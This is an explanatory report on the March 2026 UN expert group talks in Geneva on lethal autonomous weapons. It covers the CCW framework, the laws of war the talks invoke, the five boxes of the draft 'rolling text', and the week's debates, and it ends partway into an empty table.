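# The March 2026 UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons

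## The convention, the expert group and the law they work from

From 2 to 6 March 2026, states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, met in Geneva to work on draft rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). These weapons, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The states met as the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (the GGE, or expert group), which was two years into a three-year assignment and had two one-week sessions left, this one and another ending on 4 September. The group then had to report to the Review Conference in November 2026, the high-level meeting where the parties decide on future work. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the opening meeting that weapons with growing autonomy were already a reality and that the report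 would shape the parties' decision, according to an unofficial machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

### How the convention works

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text covers how states join, leave and add to it, and contains almost no rules about weapons. Those rules are in five annexed protocols, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, summarises. Protocol I bans weapons designed to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps, Protocol III protects civilians from incendiary weapons, Protocol IV bans lasers designed to blind permanently, and Protocol V deals with unexploded ordnance left after fighting.

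Article 4 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) requires a state that joins to accept at least two protocols and allows it to decline the others. Of the convention's 128 parties, 121 accept Protocol I and only 99 accept Protocol V, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine are parties, but Iran and North Korea are not. Only 85 parties took part in the annual meeting of November 2025, according to the list in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025).

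Protocol IV is the obvious precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because states agreed it in 1995, before any army had used a blinding laser. Countries are already developing and using weapons that select targets and apply force on their own, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, so the parallel is imperfect.

Any party may propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agrees, a conference must meet to consider it. The conference then adopts the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and the text enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government that dislikes one can stay out. In practice that government can also prevent the protocol's adoption, because CCW parties decide by consensus, meaning a text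 passes only if no state formally objects.

That practice has a weaker legal basis than its influence on the meetings suggests. Tim Caughley of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) that neither the convention nor its rules of procedure contains the word "consensus". Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers to Article 8 of the convention, which in turn refers to the way states adopted the convention itself. The political scientist Elvira Rosert recounts in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021) that they adopted it without a vote because delegates could not agree on how to vote. She also cites a 1995 opinion in which the UN's Office of Legal Affairs found that this failure to agree set no rule for later votes and that the conference was free to choose another procedure.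 Rosert proposed a two-thirds majority. Her argument doesn't apply to the expert group, though, because the decision that set the group's current task explicitly requires it to work and report by consensus.

The CCW's results over four decades are mixed at best. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions could not get either ban through the CCW, so they negotiated both treaties elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008. The veto can also stop a text that some states find too weak. In 2011 a Review Conference failed to agree on a protocol on cluster munitions that the United States backed. Kimball says in *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol* that the protocol would have legitimised the weapons' continued use.

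Procedure is open to the same pressure. The parties' annual meeting in November 2023 could not confirm its rules of procedure. When the expert group opened in March 2026, Russia agreed to confirm them only on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would keep to their field of competence and make no accusations against states.

### From informal meetings to the 2023 mandate

The CCW parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to the chronology in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 Review Conference then created the expert group, which first met in November 2017. Diplomats call the group "open-ended" because all CCW parties may take part, as may observer states, international organisations and non-governmental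 organisations. Its first task was to explore possible recommendations. States deliberately left that task broad because they still saw the problem very differently after three years of discussion, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

The main product of those early years was a non-binding list of eleven guiding principles. The group drew up ten in 2018 and added one on human–machine interaction in 2019. Under the principles, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans stay responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The list also includes a warning against anthropomorphising the technology and a statement that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with it. The CCW parties endorsed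 the principles in November 2019 but could not agree to begin work on a legal instrument, as the Arms Control Association reported at the time.

The group produced little over the next few years. It reached no consensus on substantive conclusions in time for the Review Conference of December 2021, and its 2022 report was short. The options under discussion had barely changed since 2018: a binding treaty, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, or no new measures. The group went somewhat further in its 2023 report, concluding that states should limit the types of target autonomous weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations, and should not deploy a system that cannot comply with the law.

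The November 2023 meeting narrowed the group's job. The United Nations' *Final report* (2023) records that the group was to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with "other possible measures", and that every state had to be able to accept the result. The group would meet for ten days a year and report to the next Review Conference, preferably finishing its work before the end of 2025.

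Both halves of the central phrase are diplomatic compromises. An "instrument" can be any formal text that states agree on, from a binding protocol to a political declaration. Its "elements" are a description of the weapons concerned, some prohibitions and some duties, and writing them is a step short of writing a treaty. "Without prejudging its nature" leaves open whether the finished text would be legally binding. Governments that want a treaty and governments that don't could therefore work on the same paragraphs, each assuming that the question of legal force would come later.

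Each side could also find support in the rest of the mandate's wording. The group was to take into account "the example of existing Protocols", which are binding, but also other options, which need not be binding. *Signs of Progress Towards LAWS Regulation* (2024), from the Geneva security-policy institute GCSP, noted that delegations read the wording in different ways at the group's first session under the new mandate, in March 2024.

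The group had no negotiating mandate, meaning a formal decision by the parties to start drafting a treaty or protocol. The advocacy organisation Article 36 noted this in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, though it thought that work on the elements could still help prepare for a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, made the same point in March 2026 when he said of its task, "Nothing less, but also nothing more."

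In den Bosch ran six sessions, two a year, for a total of 30 days of formal meetings between March 2024 and September 2026, according to his presentation of the group's work that September (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, unofficial transcript). From the second session on, delegations worked from the "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went along. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move to negotiations on the basis of that draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details of Elements* (2025). In March 2026, delegates had the version that in den Bosch had circulated on 18 December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

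### The rules of war that the talks invoke

States had agreed since the early sessions that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagreed on whether the existing law is clear enough. Most of that disagreement concerned six rules, none of which were written with autonomous weapons in mind.

Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may fire on a column of tanks but not on the bus of fleeing villagers behind it. The rule also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. This matters for autonomous weapons because a sensor that can recognise a uniform or a rifle may not be able to tell that a soldier is surrendering.

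Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Flattening an occupied apartment block to destroy one parked supply truck would break the rule. The same damage might be lawful if the target were the headquarters directing an offensive. The rule sets no numerical ratio, so someone has to judge, and both the expected harm and the military advantage can change within minutes.

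Precautions in attack are the practical steps attackers must take to protect civilians. They must verify the target, choose the weapon and timing that will do the least incidental harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the facts change. For example, if a school bus drives onto a bridge that an aircrew is about to bomb, and waiting a minute would spare the children and still allow the crew to destroy the bridge, the crew must wait.

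A person using a rifle or a guided bomb usually makes these judgements about a particular target shortly before firing. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to make them earlier, for targets the weapon has not yet found, and has to predict what the surroundings will be like when it finds them. This seems to be the main legal difficulty that autonomy adds. How serious it is depends a good deal on the setting. The commander has far less to predict if the weapon searches for warships in open sea for ten minutes than if it searches a town for a day.

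The ban on unnecessary suffering protects combatants. It outlaws weapons that by their nature cause more injury than is needed to put an enemy out of action. Protocol I, for example, forbids shells that fill a soldier's body with plastic splinters invisible to X-rays, because the splinters make the wound harder to treat and gain the attacker nothing. The ban concerns what a weapon does to the body, so it has only a limited bearing on who or what chose the target.

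The Martens clause is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". An army could not, for example, justify attacking a village with a new kind of drone swarm by arguing that no treaty mentions swarms. The clause appears in the CCW's preamble and, nearly word for word, in the rolling text. Human Rights Watch argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons would breach it, but lawyers disagree over whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only guides how other rules are interpreted.

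Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that is separate from the CCW's own protocols, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Before an army buys a drone designed to attack armoured vehicles, for example, its lawyers and engineers should establish whether the sensor can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

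Many states in the 2019 talks saw legal reviews of new weapons as a good way to keep autonomous weapons lawful. Austria doubted that reviews would be enough, because each state conducts its own at its own discretion, so there is no common standard. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, added that functions built on machine learning are hard to review. The United States and Israel are also not party to Additional Protocol I, which requires the reviews. Under the rolling text, all states "should" conduct them, wording that does not create an obligation.

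### Remote control, autonomy and decision support

News reports often use "AI weapons" or "killer robots" for three different things, and the expert group's draft covers only one of them. Suppose a brigade wants to destroy enemy missile launchers hidden in a valley.

It could send a remotely piloted drone. An operator many kilometres away watches the video, recognises a launcher and fires. The operator is in a safer place but still chooses this target at this moment.

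It could instead send an autonomous weapon. The operator sets a search area, a time limit and a target profile, which is the set of sensor features, such as shape, heat or radar signal, that the weapon uses to recognize a target. After launch, it attacks whatever matches. The operator may not know in advance which launcher it will hit, when it will strike, or whether what it hits will be a launcher at all. Under the rolling text's working description, which delegations still disputed in March, such a weapon counts as a LAWS even though a human set the parameters. A working paper circulated by the United Nations (2022) described much the same feature, in which the operator relies on the system to select and engage targets and has not identified a specific one before switching it on. Neither description requires artificial intelligence, so a weapon with a fairly simple sensor could qualify.

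The brigade could instead use an AI decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and proposes targets to people. It might sift satellite images and intercepted signals and list ten suspected launchers. An officer then decides which to attack, and a crew or missile battery, rather than the software, carries out the attack.

One machine can move between these categories during a flight. When jamming cuts the link to a remotely piloted drone, its software may continue towards the launcher the pilot had already picked, in which case a human has still selected the target. If the software searches for another launcher instead, the drone has become an autonomous weapon.

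Decision support is harder to distinguish from autonomy in practice than on paper, because the difference rests on the officer's decision. An officer may approve each proposal within seconds, without the time or information to question it. The system then stays outside the draft's description of a LAWS, even though the officer adds little judgement to the attack. In its 2024 statement to the group, GCSP warned that algorithms already assist targeting heavily, under varying degrees of human oversight, and pointed to research on automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's suggestion.

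## The draft text and its September 2026 deadline

The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS is only a few pages long. It has five numbered parts, which diplomats call boxes:

- Box I describes which weapons the text covers.
- Box II restates existing law and confirms that it applies to those weapons.
- Box III bans some weapons and some uses, and sets out the human role required when forces use the rest.
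- Box IV lists what states should do before they field such a weapon and throughout its life, such as legal review and testing.
- Box V deals with responsibility, training and the investigation of incidents.

### Box II: existing law, addressed to people

Box II's five paragraphs restate law that most delegations already accept and create no new rules. Under that law, parties to a war do not have an unlimited choice of weapons. IHL governs every weapon, whatever its technology, in civil wars as well as wars between states, and the Martens clause covers cases the treaties do not. Paragraph 4 applies IHL in full to "the development and use of LAWS".

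Under paragraph 3, IHL places obligations on states, parties to an armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines". If an autonomous drone destroys a clinic, the drone has not broken the law, because it has no legal duties. Investigators would have to ask what the commander knew about the drone before launching it, and whether the state that fielded it had tested it properly. For the same reason, Box III concerns weapons that people cannot use in compliance with IHL, rather than weapons that themselves fail to comply.

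Governments draw opposite conclusions from this rule. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that Russia and the United States, among others, think existing law is enough. Other governments, in den Bosch said in the same report, want new rules to close what they see as an accountability gap, because the law's obligations fall on states and individuals.

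In March 2025, the fifth paragraph of Box II dealt with human control and judgement. Australia's delegate asked to move it, arguing that the concept was not an existing rule of IHL, according to an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025). In den Bosch moved the concept to Box III in the December version. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports his explanation that Box II covers existing law and Box III covers obligations specific to LAWS. Governments that want strong rules can therefore no longer point to Box II as evidence that the law already requires human control.

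Delegations also argued in 2025 over the word "development". Pakistan wanted the rules to cover the design stage, because design largely determines whether a weapon can be used lawfully. South Korea opposed writing "development and use" into every paragraph, and said the United States, India and Australia shared its view. The December text falls between these positions, with both words in Box II but only "use" in the opening bans of Box III.

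Other requests for Box II failed. Finland, France and Mexico wanted to cut the opening words of the Martens clause, which limit it to cases that the CCW and other agreements do not cover, but those words stayed. India wanted a line to protect civilian research on autonomous technology, which its delegate called very important for developing countries. The December text has no such line, and India asked for it again on 2 March.

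### Box III: bans on use, limits on stockpiles

Paragraph 1 of Box III prohibits all use of a LAWS that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. Paragraph 2 prohibits using a LAWS if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires in the circumstances. Paragraph 3 prohibits directing LAWS at civilians or civilian objects. Paragraph 5 allows the use of LAWS only in accordance with IHL.

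The ban in paragraph 1 concerns the weapon itself, while the ban in paragraph 2 concerns the circumstances in which it is used. Paragraph 1 might allow a munition that homes in on any warm engine, since a commander could use it lawfully against a tank column in an empty desert. Paragraph 2 would probably forbid launching the same munition over a town, where buses and ambulances also have warm engines.

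These four paragraphs appear to prohibit nothing that was lawful before. A weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful to use, and deliberate attacks on civilians are war crimes whatever the weapon. France's ambassador, who supported the draft, told the group on 2 March that the text was meant to dispel doubt about which uses are unlawful, not to revolutionise the conduct of hostilities, according to the United Nations transcript. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wanted the text to go beyond restating the law by clarifying how the rules apply to autonomous weapons and adding specific measures. Paragraph 2 comes closest to that standard because it ties a general duty to whether the people using a particular weapon can predict and limit what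 it will do in a given setting.

Paragraph 4 goes beyond use. If people cannot use a LAWS in line with IHL, states "shall refrain" from making it, acquiring it in any other way, stockpiling it or transferring it. This is a larger step, since much of IHL regulates how armies use weapons rather than which weapons they possess. The list omits development, so a state could design such a weapon without breaching the paragraph. Paragraph 8 covers design only loosely, providing that the box's prohibitions and measures "must be taken into account" in design, development and use.

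Paragraph 4 also has an exception for training and for developing countermeasures. States may keep, acquire or transfer the minimum quantity of forbidden weapons necessary for these purposes, and must destroy them when that need ends. For example, an army that expects to face an enemy's unlawful drones might want a few to test its jammers.

States outside the CCW, international organisations and civil society groups criticised this exception in an online consultation for observers on 28 January 2026. According to Acheson, in den Bosch, who held the meeting between two similar consultations with the treaty's parties, told the observers that the clause came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the 2008 treaty that bans those weapons. Participants replied that he had borrowed selectively. The cluster munitions treaty is legally binding and requires states to report on what they keep. The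 draft had no reporting or transparency duties, so outsiders could not check whether a state's "minimum quantity" was ten weapons or ten thousand. One participant called the clause a partial copy of an imperfect model and wanted it removed.

The objection looks sound, and the comparison has another problem. An inspector can recognise a cluster munition by its construction, but under the draft the owner of a particular LAWS would make the legal judgement about whether anyone can use it lawfully. A government that considers its weapon lawful would never need the exception and would face no limit on its stockpile.

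### Box IV: review, testing and bias

Everything in Box IV depends on its introductory line, under which states "should" take the listed steps "in addition to their legal obligations".

The list begins with the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires of its parties. Some participants in the January consultation wanted reviews, testing and training to be obligations rather than recommendations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called for the same change in its March statement to the group, *Box IV* (2026). A year earlier, Mexico had suggested instead placing the duty to review in Box II, among the existing rules.

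The effect of the weaker verb depends on the state. For a party to Additional Protocol I, the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" leaves the existing duty intact. For states outside the protocol, the draft would be only advice, though some of them already review their weapons as national policy, as Pakistan's delegate noted in 2025. The verb probably matters more in the rest of the list, because no treaty specifically requires states to test for bias in data sets. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete the phrase about legal obligations because it wanted the whole list to become law.

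Paragraph 2 recommends reviewing later changes to a weapon if they have a "significant impact" on how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots objected to "significant", which had been dropped from the draft and then restored. Software changes often, and even a modest update can alter what a system recognises as a tank. The state that owns the weapon would decide which updates were significant. Some observers also wanted such updates to trigger new training for the system's users.

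Paragraph 4 concerns whether those people understand the weapon. Under it, states should test and evaluate the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and train its operators and the commanders responsible for it. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the paragraph but thought that simulations, though they can indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave (those that always respond to the same input in the same way), are not a reliable test of more complex ones. Engineers can measure a complex system's error rate over thousands of trials, but that rate holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy has every reason to create different ones.

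Under paragraph 5, states should prevent and mitigate unintended bias, including bias in data sets. If the armed men in a system's training images nearly all wear one kind of regional dress, the system may learn to treat the dress as a sign of a fighter. A farmer in the same clothes would then be in danger. Some observers therefore wanted the text to tie bias explicitly to the rule of distinction. Stop Killer Robots argued that developers can reduce bias but never eliminate it, and called this a key reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The draft's wording partly supports the claim that bias can't be eliminated, since states would have to act only "as much as possible".

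In den Bosch had changed this paragraph in December. He replaced "detect, correct or mitigate" with "prevent and mitigate", which puts more weight on acting before harm occurs. He also removed a reference to AI models, to avoid implying that the recommendation applied only to them.

Paragraph 6 mentions automation bias in a single sentence. Stop Killer Robots welcomed it and asked states to discuss at which points the risk would arise. That isn't obvious for a LAWS, which attacks without an operator approving the target. The bias would have to affect people's decisions before or during the attack. For example, a commander might trust the system's record from other battlefields and set too large a search area, or someone watching a doubtful attack might assume that the machine has detected something the humans have not.

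Several participants in January also noticed that the December text no longer included earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability (the ability to reconstruct why a system acted as it did). Stop Killer Robots proposed restoring it in Box III or, failing that, in paragraph 4 of Box IV.

### Box V: who answers for the weapon

Box V begins with the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, which also appears in the 2019 guiding principles. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain accountable for their decisions about LAWS throughout the weapon's life. Paragraph 2 adds that states must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. Stop Killer Robots supported this in *Box V* (2026), another statement to the March session, but argued that nobody can be meaningfully responsible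 for what a weapon did if nobody meaningfully controlled it.

Under paragraph 3, states should give the people who will be accountable interfaces they can understand, guidance consistent with IHL, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. Without these, a junior operator could be held accountable for a weapon error they had no realistic chance of foreseeing.

The last two paragraphs deal with violations. States must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people or on territory under their jurisdiction. They must also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve a breach of IHL. Because these mechanisms are internal, each state would investigate its own strikes, and the draft creates no outside body and no duty to publish the findings. A harmless malfunction in an empty field would probably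 not count as such an incident, although engineers might learn as much from it as from a fatal one.

### How much depends on the verbs

The strength of each provision depends largely on its verb. The table shows the effect each of the four main verb forms would have if states turned the draft into a treaty without rewording it.

| Wording | Example | Effect in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| "It is prohibited" | Using a LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit (Box III) | A ban on the act, whoever commits it |
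| "shall refrain" | Manufacturing or stockpiling LAWS that nobody can use lawfully (Box III) | A binding limit on states, subject to the exception for training and countermeasures |
| "must" | Having mechanisms to investigate possible violations (Box V) | A duty on states to act |
| "should" | Reviewing, testing and checking for bias (Box IV) | A recommendation that a state can decline without breaking the treaty |

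"Shall refrain" sounds milder than "it is prohibited", but in a treaty both would bind. "Should" would only advise, which produces some odd results. For example, a state would have to be able to investigate an autonomous strike that killed civilians, but would only be advised to train the operator beforehand. Strong wording can also impose a weak duty, as in paragraph 8 of Box III, which says states "must" take the rules into account.

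The draft mixes verbs because the group's mandate left open whether the elements would end up in a treaty or a political declaration. In a declaration, "must" would be no more legally binding than "should", though a government that ignored it might face greater political consequences.

### A text that nobody had yet agreed

The draft opens by stating that nothing has reached consensus until everything has, but that the group "provisionally found consensus" on the formulations that follow. The American delegate disputed this on 2 March. He told the meeting that the document reflected a proposal by the Chair, not provisional consensus, a view he thought the room shared. He had made the same point at earlier meetings.

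Judging by that meeting, he was right. In den Bosch himself had just called the December version "an honest attempt" to take account of comments that sometimes diverged, and delegations spent the rest of the morning proposing changes to Box I alone. Only one phrase in the draft is in square brackets, which diplomats usually use to mark disputed wording, so the text looked more settled than it was. The label mattered because a government that reopened a provisionally agreed paragraph would seem to be going back on its word, while any government could still freely reject a paragraph that was only the Chair's proposal.

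Even full agreement would not have bound any state, because the group was only drafting elements. Several of the draft's supporters emphasized this. Pakistan's delegate called the text a "comprehensive menu" for a future instrument, Portugal's described it as terms of reference for later negotiations, and Spain's stressed that the group was not negotiating a binding treaty.

An agreed text could still matter as the starting point for a treaty, so delegations cared where it would appear in the group's final report. At the closing meeting on 6 March, In den Bosch said the elements could go into the report's conclusions or into an annex, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The guiding principles had gone into an annex in 2019. Belgium wanted a report that preserved the text without making every delegation endorse every word. Pakistan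 preferred an annex because, its delegate said, the group had sat until one or two in the morning in 2023, with delegates asking each other what they could live with, and had ended up deleting almost everything.

### September, November and the end of the year

The expert group's own deadline was 4 September 2026, the last day of its final session and months after the date preferred in its mandate. The group would have five days to agree on the elements and adopt a report on them. In den Bosch said in March that he had "only one more chance" to produce a full revision.

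Much of the work therefore fell between the sessions. Russia's delegate asked for a draft report by the beginning of June, because several ministries in Moscow would have to examine it and the summer holidays would slow them down. UNODA (2026) lists a new rolling text dated 5 June, a draft report circulated on 7 July and a revised draft circulated on 3 September, the day before the session ended. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a later statement by in den Bosch to the Review Conference's preparatory committee.

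That report could not determine what happened next. In den Bosch had said in March that he did not plan to include recommendations or open a discussion of arrangements after September. He left those questions to the Review Conference of 16–20 November, where the parties could open negotiations on a protocol, continue the talks in some other form or do neither. Russia supported this approach and said it would be no tragedy if the group made no recommendations. A year before the conference, Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported that it seemed hard to find anyone to preside over it. The Eastern European states had given up their turn to nominate a president, so the task fell to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries.

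The most ambitious deadline came from outside the CCW, from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who wanted states to agree a binding treaty on LAWS by 2026. His goal did not legally bind the expert group. In den Bosch told Le Poidevin in March that the deadline would realistically be missed. His view fits the calendar. If the Review Conference had opened negotiations on its last day, diplomats who had spent two and a half years on non-binding elements would have had less than six weeks of 2026 left to write a treaty.

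## What happened in the room from 2 to 6 March

The March session had ten formal meetings, two each day, and two closed evening meetings. In den Bosch planned to take delegations through the whole draft in the first half of the week, note provisional agreement wherever nobody objected, and spend the second half on the rest. According to Varella's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026), delegations got through all five boxes by Wednesday and then debated revised versions of two of them. By Friday evening, they had not reached consensus on any of the five.

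### Monday: who could speak, and about what

The session began with a video message from Nakamitsu, who took a side on matters that delegations were still disputing. According to the unofficial transcript of the opening meeting (United Nations, 2026), she said that people must keep judgement and control in every use of force and that the group's elements could form the basis for negotiating a binding treaty within the CCW.

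Delegations then had to confirm the rules of procedure. Russia's condition was that non-governmental organisations speak only within their competence and accuse no state. Its delegate argued that chapter 10 of the rules gives these organisations no automatic right to speak in plenary meetings. He was willing to let them speak and submit papers on the terms Russia had proposed in 2024 and 2025, and said their technical and legal expertise could help the group. But he warned that if anyone ignored those terms, the decision confirming the rules would be void and the group would have to take up the question again. Because the group works by consensus, reopening the question could have used up days of its limited time.

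In den Bosch took note of the condition without accepting or rejecting it. He said he wanted a substantial technical debate and promised to use his powers under the rules while upholding the rights of delegations. Nobody else asked for the floor, so he declared the rules confirmed. This allowed Russia to regard its condition as accepted while other delegations treated it as one state's opinion.

On Wednesday, campaigners from Stop Killer Robots made two statements about the wording of the draft, one on Box IV (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) and one on Box V. After the session, Varella, who coordinates the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, published an article that criticised the United States by name for its military use of AI. Russia's condition may have restrained what campaigners said in the room, although speakers debating draft paragraphs have little reason to accuse anyone.

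States faced limits too. In den Bosch skipped the usual round of general statements and asked delegations to keep any general remarks to three minutes, or five when speaking for a group. He allowed each delegation at most three two-minute rights of reply and asked everyone to avoid political statements unrelated to the draft. On Friday Belgium's delegate called the group's capacity for technical debate both its strength and its Achilles heel. He said that too much politics would halt the talks, but too little might turn the forum into a debating club.

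### The first reading, Monday to Wednesday

The reading began on Monday morning with Box I, which describes the weapons the draft covers. Several governments that wanted a broad description disliked the words "identify" and "lethal", but Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland said they could accept them with suitable clarifications. The United States proposed five changes to the opening paragraph and new wording for the subparagraphs, and In den Bosch asked for the proposals in writing. Pakistan's delegate urged colleagues not to spend the week on Box I, because the actual limits on weapons were in the later boxes. The group returned to Box I on Thursday.

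Switzerland's delegate said his delegation had only a few outstanding concerns and warned against taking its silence on a paragraph as a lack of support. Delegations that are content with a paragraph have little reason to discuss it, so a transcript of such a reading probably makes a draft look more contested than it is.

UNODA lists two side events on Tuesday. At one, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and Canada's defence department presented a study of how armed forces buy military AI. At the other, UNIDIR previewed a field manual for officials, with realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and questions about how IHL would apply in each. Stop Killer Robots held its own event on Wednesday, with recommendations for the Review Conference.

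### From over 40 supporters to over 70

On Monday, delegates referred to the "42" states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By then, that number had described two slightly different groups. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) was made on behalf of 39 parties to the convention, and three observer states, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand, associated themselves with it. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined in November, bringing the total to 46 countries according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* The written version, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), names 42 parties and two observers. It omits Malawi and Samoa, which were both on the September list.

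Signing created no legal obligation. The signatories declared that the rolling text was sufficient to fulfil the group's mandate and that they were ready to begin negotiations based on it within the CCW. They invited every other party to support that goal. They said they would keep improving the text until the mandate ended and leave any remaining differences to the negotiations. They endorsed the text's "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

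The working paper refers throughout to "an instrument", without specifying that it should be legally binding. Some signatories clearly wanted a treaty, and Panama's delegate called on Monday for a binding Protocol VI. But a government could sign the paper without taking a position on whether the instrument should be binding, which may have made it easier to gather signatures.

The text was also changing. The September statement was about the 12 May 2025 version, which Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) links to. On 2 March, Brazil and Switzerland said the December version was still a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Switzerland's delegate hoped more parties would join the 42.

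Varella reported that more governments had joined by the end of the week, including a group of African states, bringing the number of supporting states past 70. Only five African states had signed the November paper (Angola, Lesotho, Mozambique, Nigeria and Sierra Leone).

The total includes states that have no vote in the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) put it at over 70 in August, when 66 of the states were parties to the convention. By the end of the September session the total was 76, including 70 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The 70 parties were a majority of the convention's 128, but the expert group could not adopt anything by majority. The November list also lacked the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom.

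### Revised boxes and closed evenings

Robert in den Bosch circulated new versions of Boxes I, II and III on Wednesday night. Delegations had one night to study them before debating Box I on Thursday morning. They took up Box III that afternoon and continued on Friday morning. The hardest question was the human role. The American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Many delegations objected that this was too weak.

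In den Bosch had scheduled the two informal meetings for Tuesday and Thursday, from seven to nine in the evening. Civil society groups were not present. The Thursday meeting seems to have made a difference, because France's delegate said the next day that its spirit of compromise had encouraged his delegation.

Austria's delegate went further, describing "some breakthrough" on one key issue on Friday morning and a halfway breakthrough on another earlier in the week. According to the transcript of the closing meeting (United Nations, 2026), the delegate did not name either issue. The first was probably the human role, since delegations discussed Box III that morning and in den Bosch also reported progress on it after "yesterday evening and today". The second may have been the description of the weapons in Box I.

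Informal meetings let diplomats try out compromises without putting them on the record, but they strain some delegations. Austria noted this and asked that the formal session in September revisit some of the informal discussions. Australia wanted the consultations to focus on unresolved issues, with topics circulated in advance so governments could prepare possible compromises. Canada asked for notice of what the evening sessions in September would cover. Pakistan's delegate said his delegation was small but would attend however many meetings in den Bosch thought necessary.

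### Friday: conclusions or annex

The last formal meeting was scheduled for three hours on Friday afternoon but lasted about 50 minutes, according to UN Web TV's *10th Meeting* (2026). Most of it concerned the report that the group would adopt in September. In den Bosch wanted to keep the procedural parts short and, if the group had agreed on a set of elements, to state that in the conclusions. Delegations then discussed whether the elements themselves should appear in the conclusions or in an annex.

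Brazil preferred an annex because it would preserve the elements as a coherent, standalone text. Pakistan gave a similar reason and said later work should be able to build on the text. It added that the conclusions could still comment on where states had converged, and it wanted to avoid a repeat of the late-night deletions of 2023. Austria also saw the elements as a unit and thought an annex was the most logical place for them, but it was flexible. France could accept either option.

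Russia wanted the conclusions to contain the points on which states agreed, without subsections. Its delegate argued that time spent on the report's structure would be better spent finding compromises.

Whether the elements went into the conclusions or an annex could affect how delegations edited the text. Delegations could more easily bargain away elements one by one if they were scattered through the conclusions, while a later negotiating conference could take over a whole annex. A delegation could still veto an annex, however.

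Pakistan also thought it would be useful for the group to agree on clear recommendations about what should follow, but in den Bosch did not intend to include any, and nobody pressed the point.

### In den Bosch's assessment and other accounts

In den Bosch closed the session by saying the week had brought "substantive progress" and had met his expectations on the description of the weapons and the human role. He was more guarded about the individual boxes.

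| Box | Debate during the week | In den Bosch's assessment on Friday |
|---|---|---|
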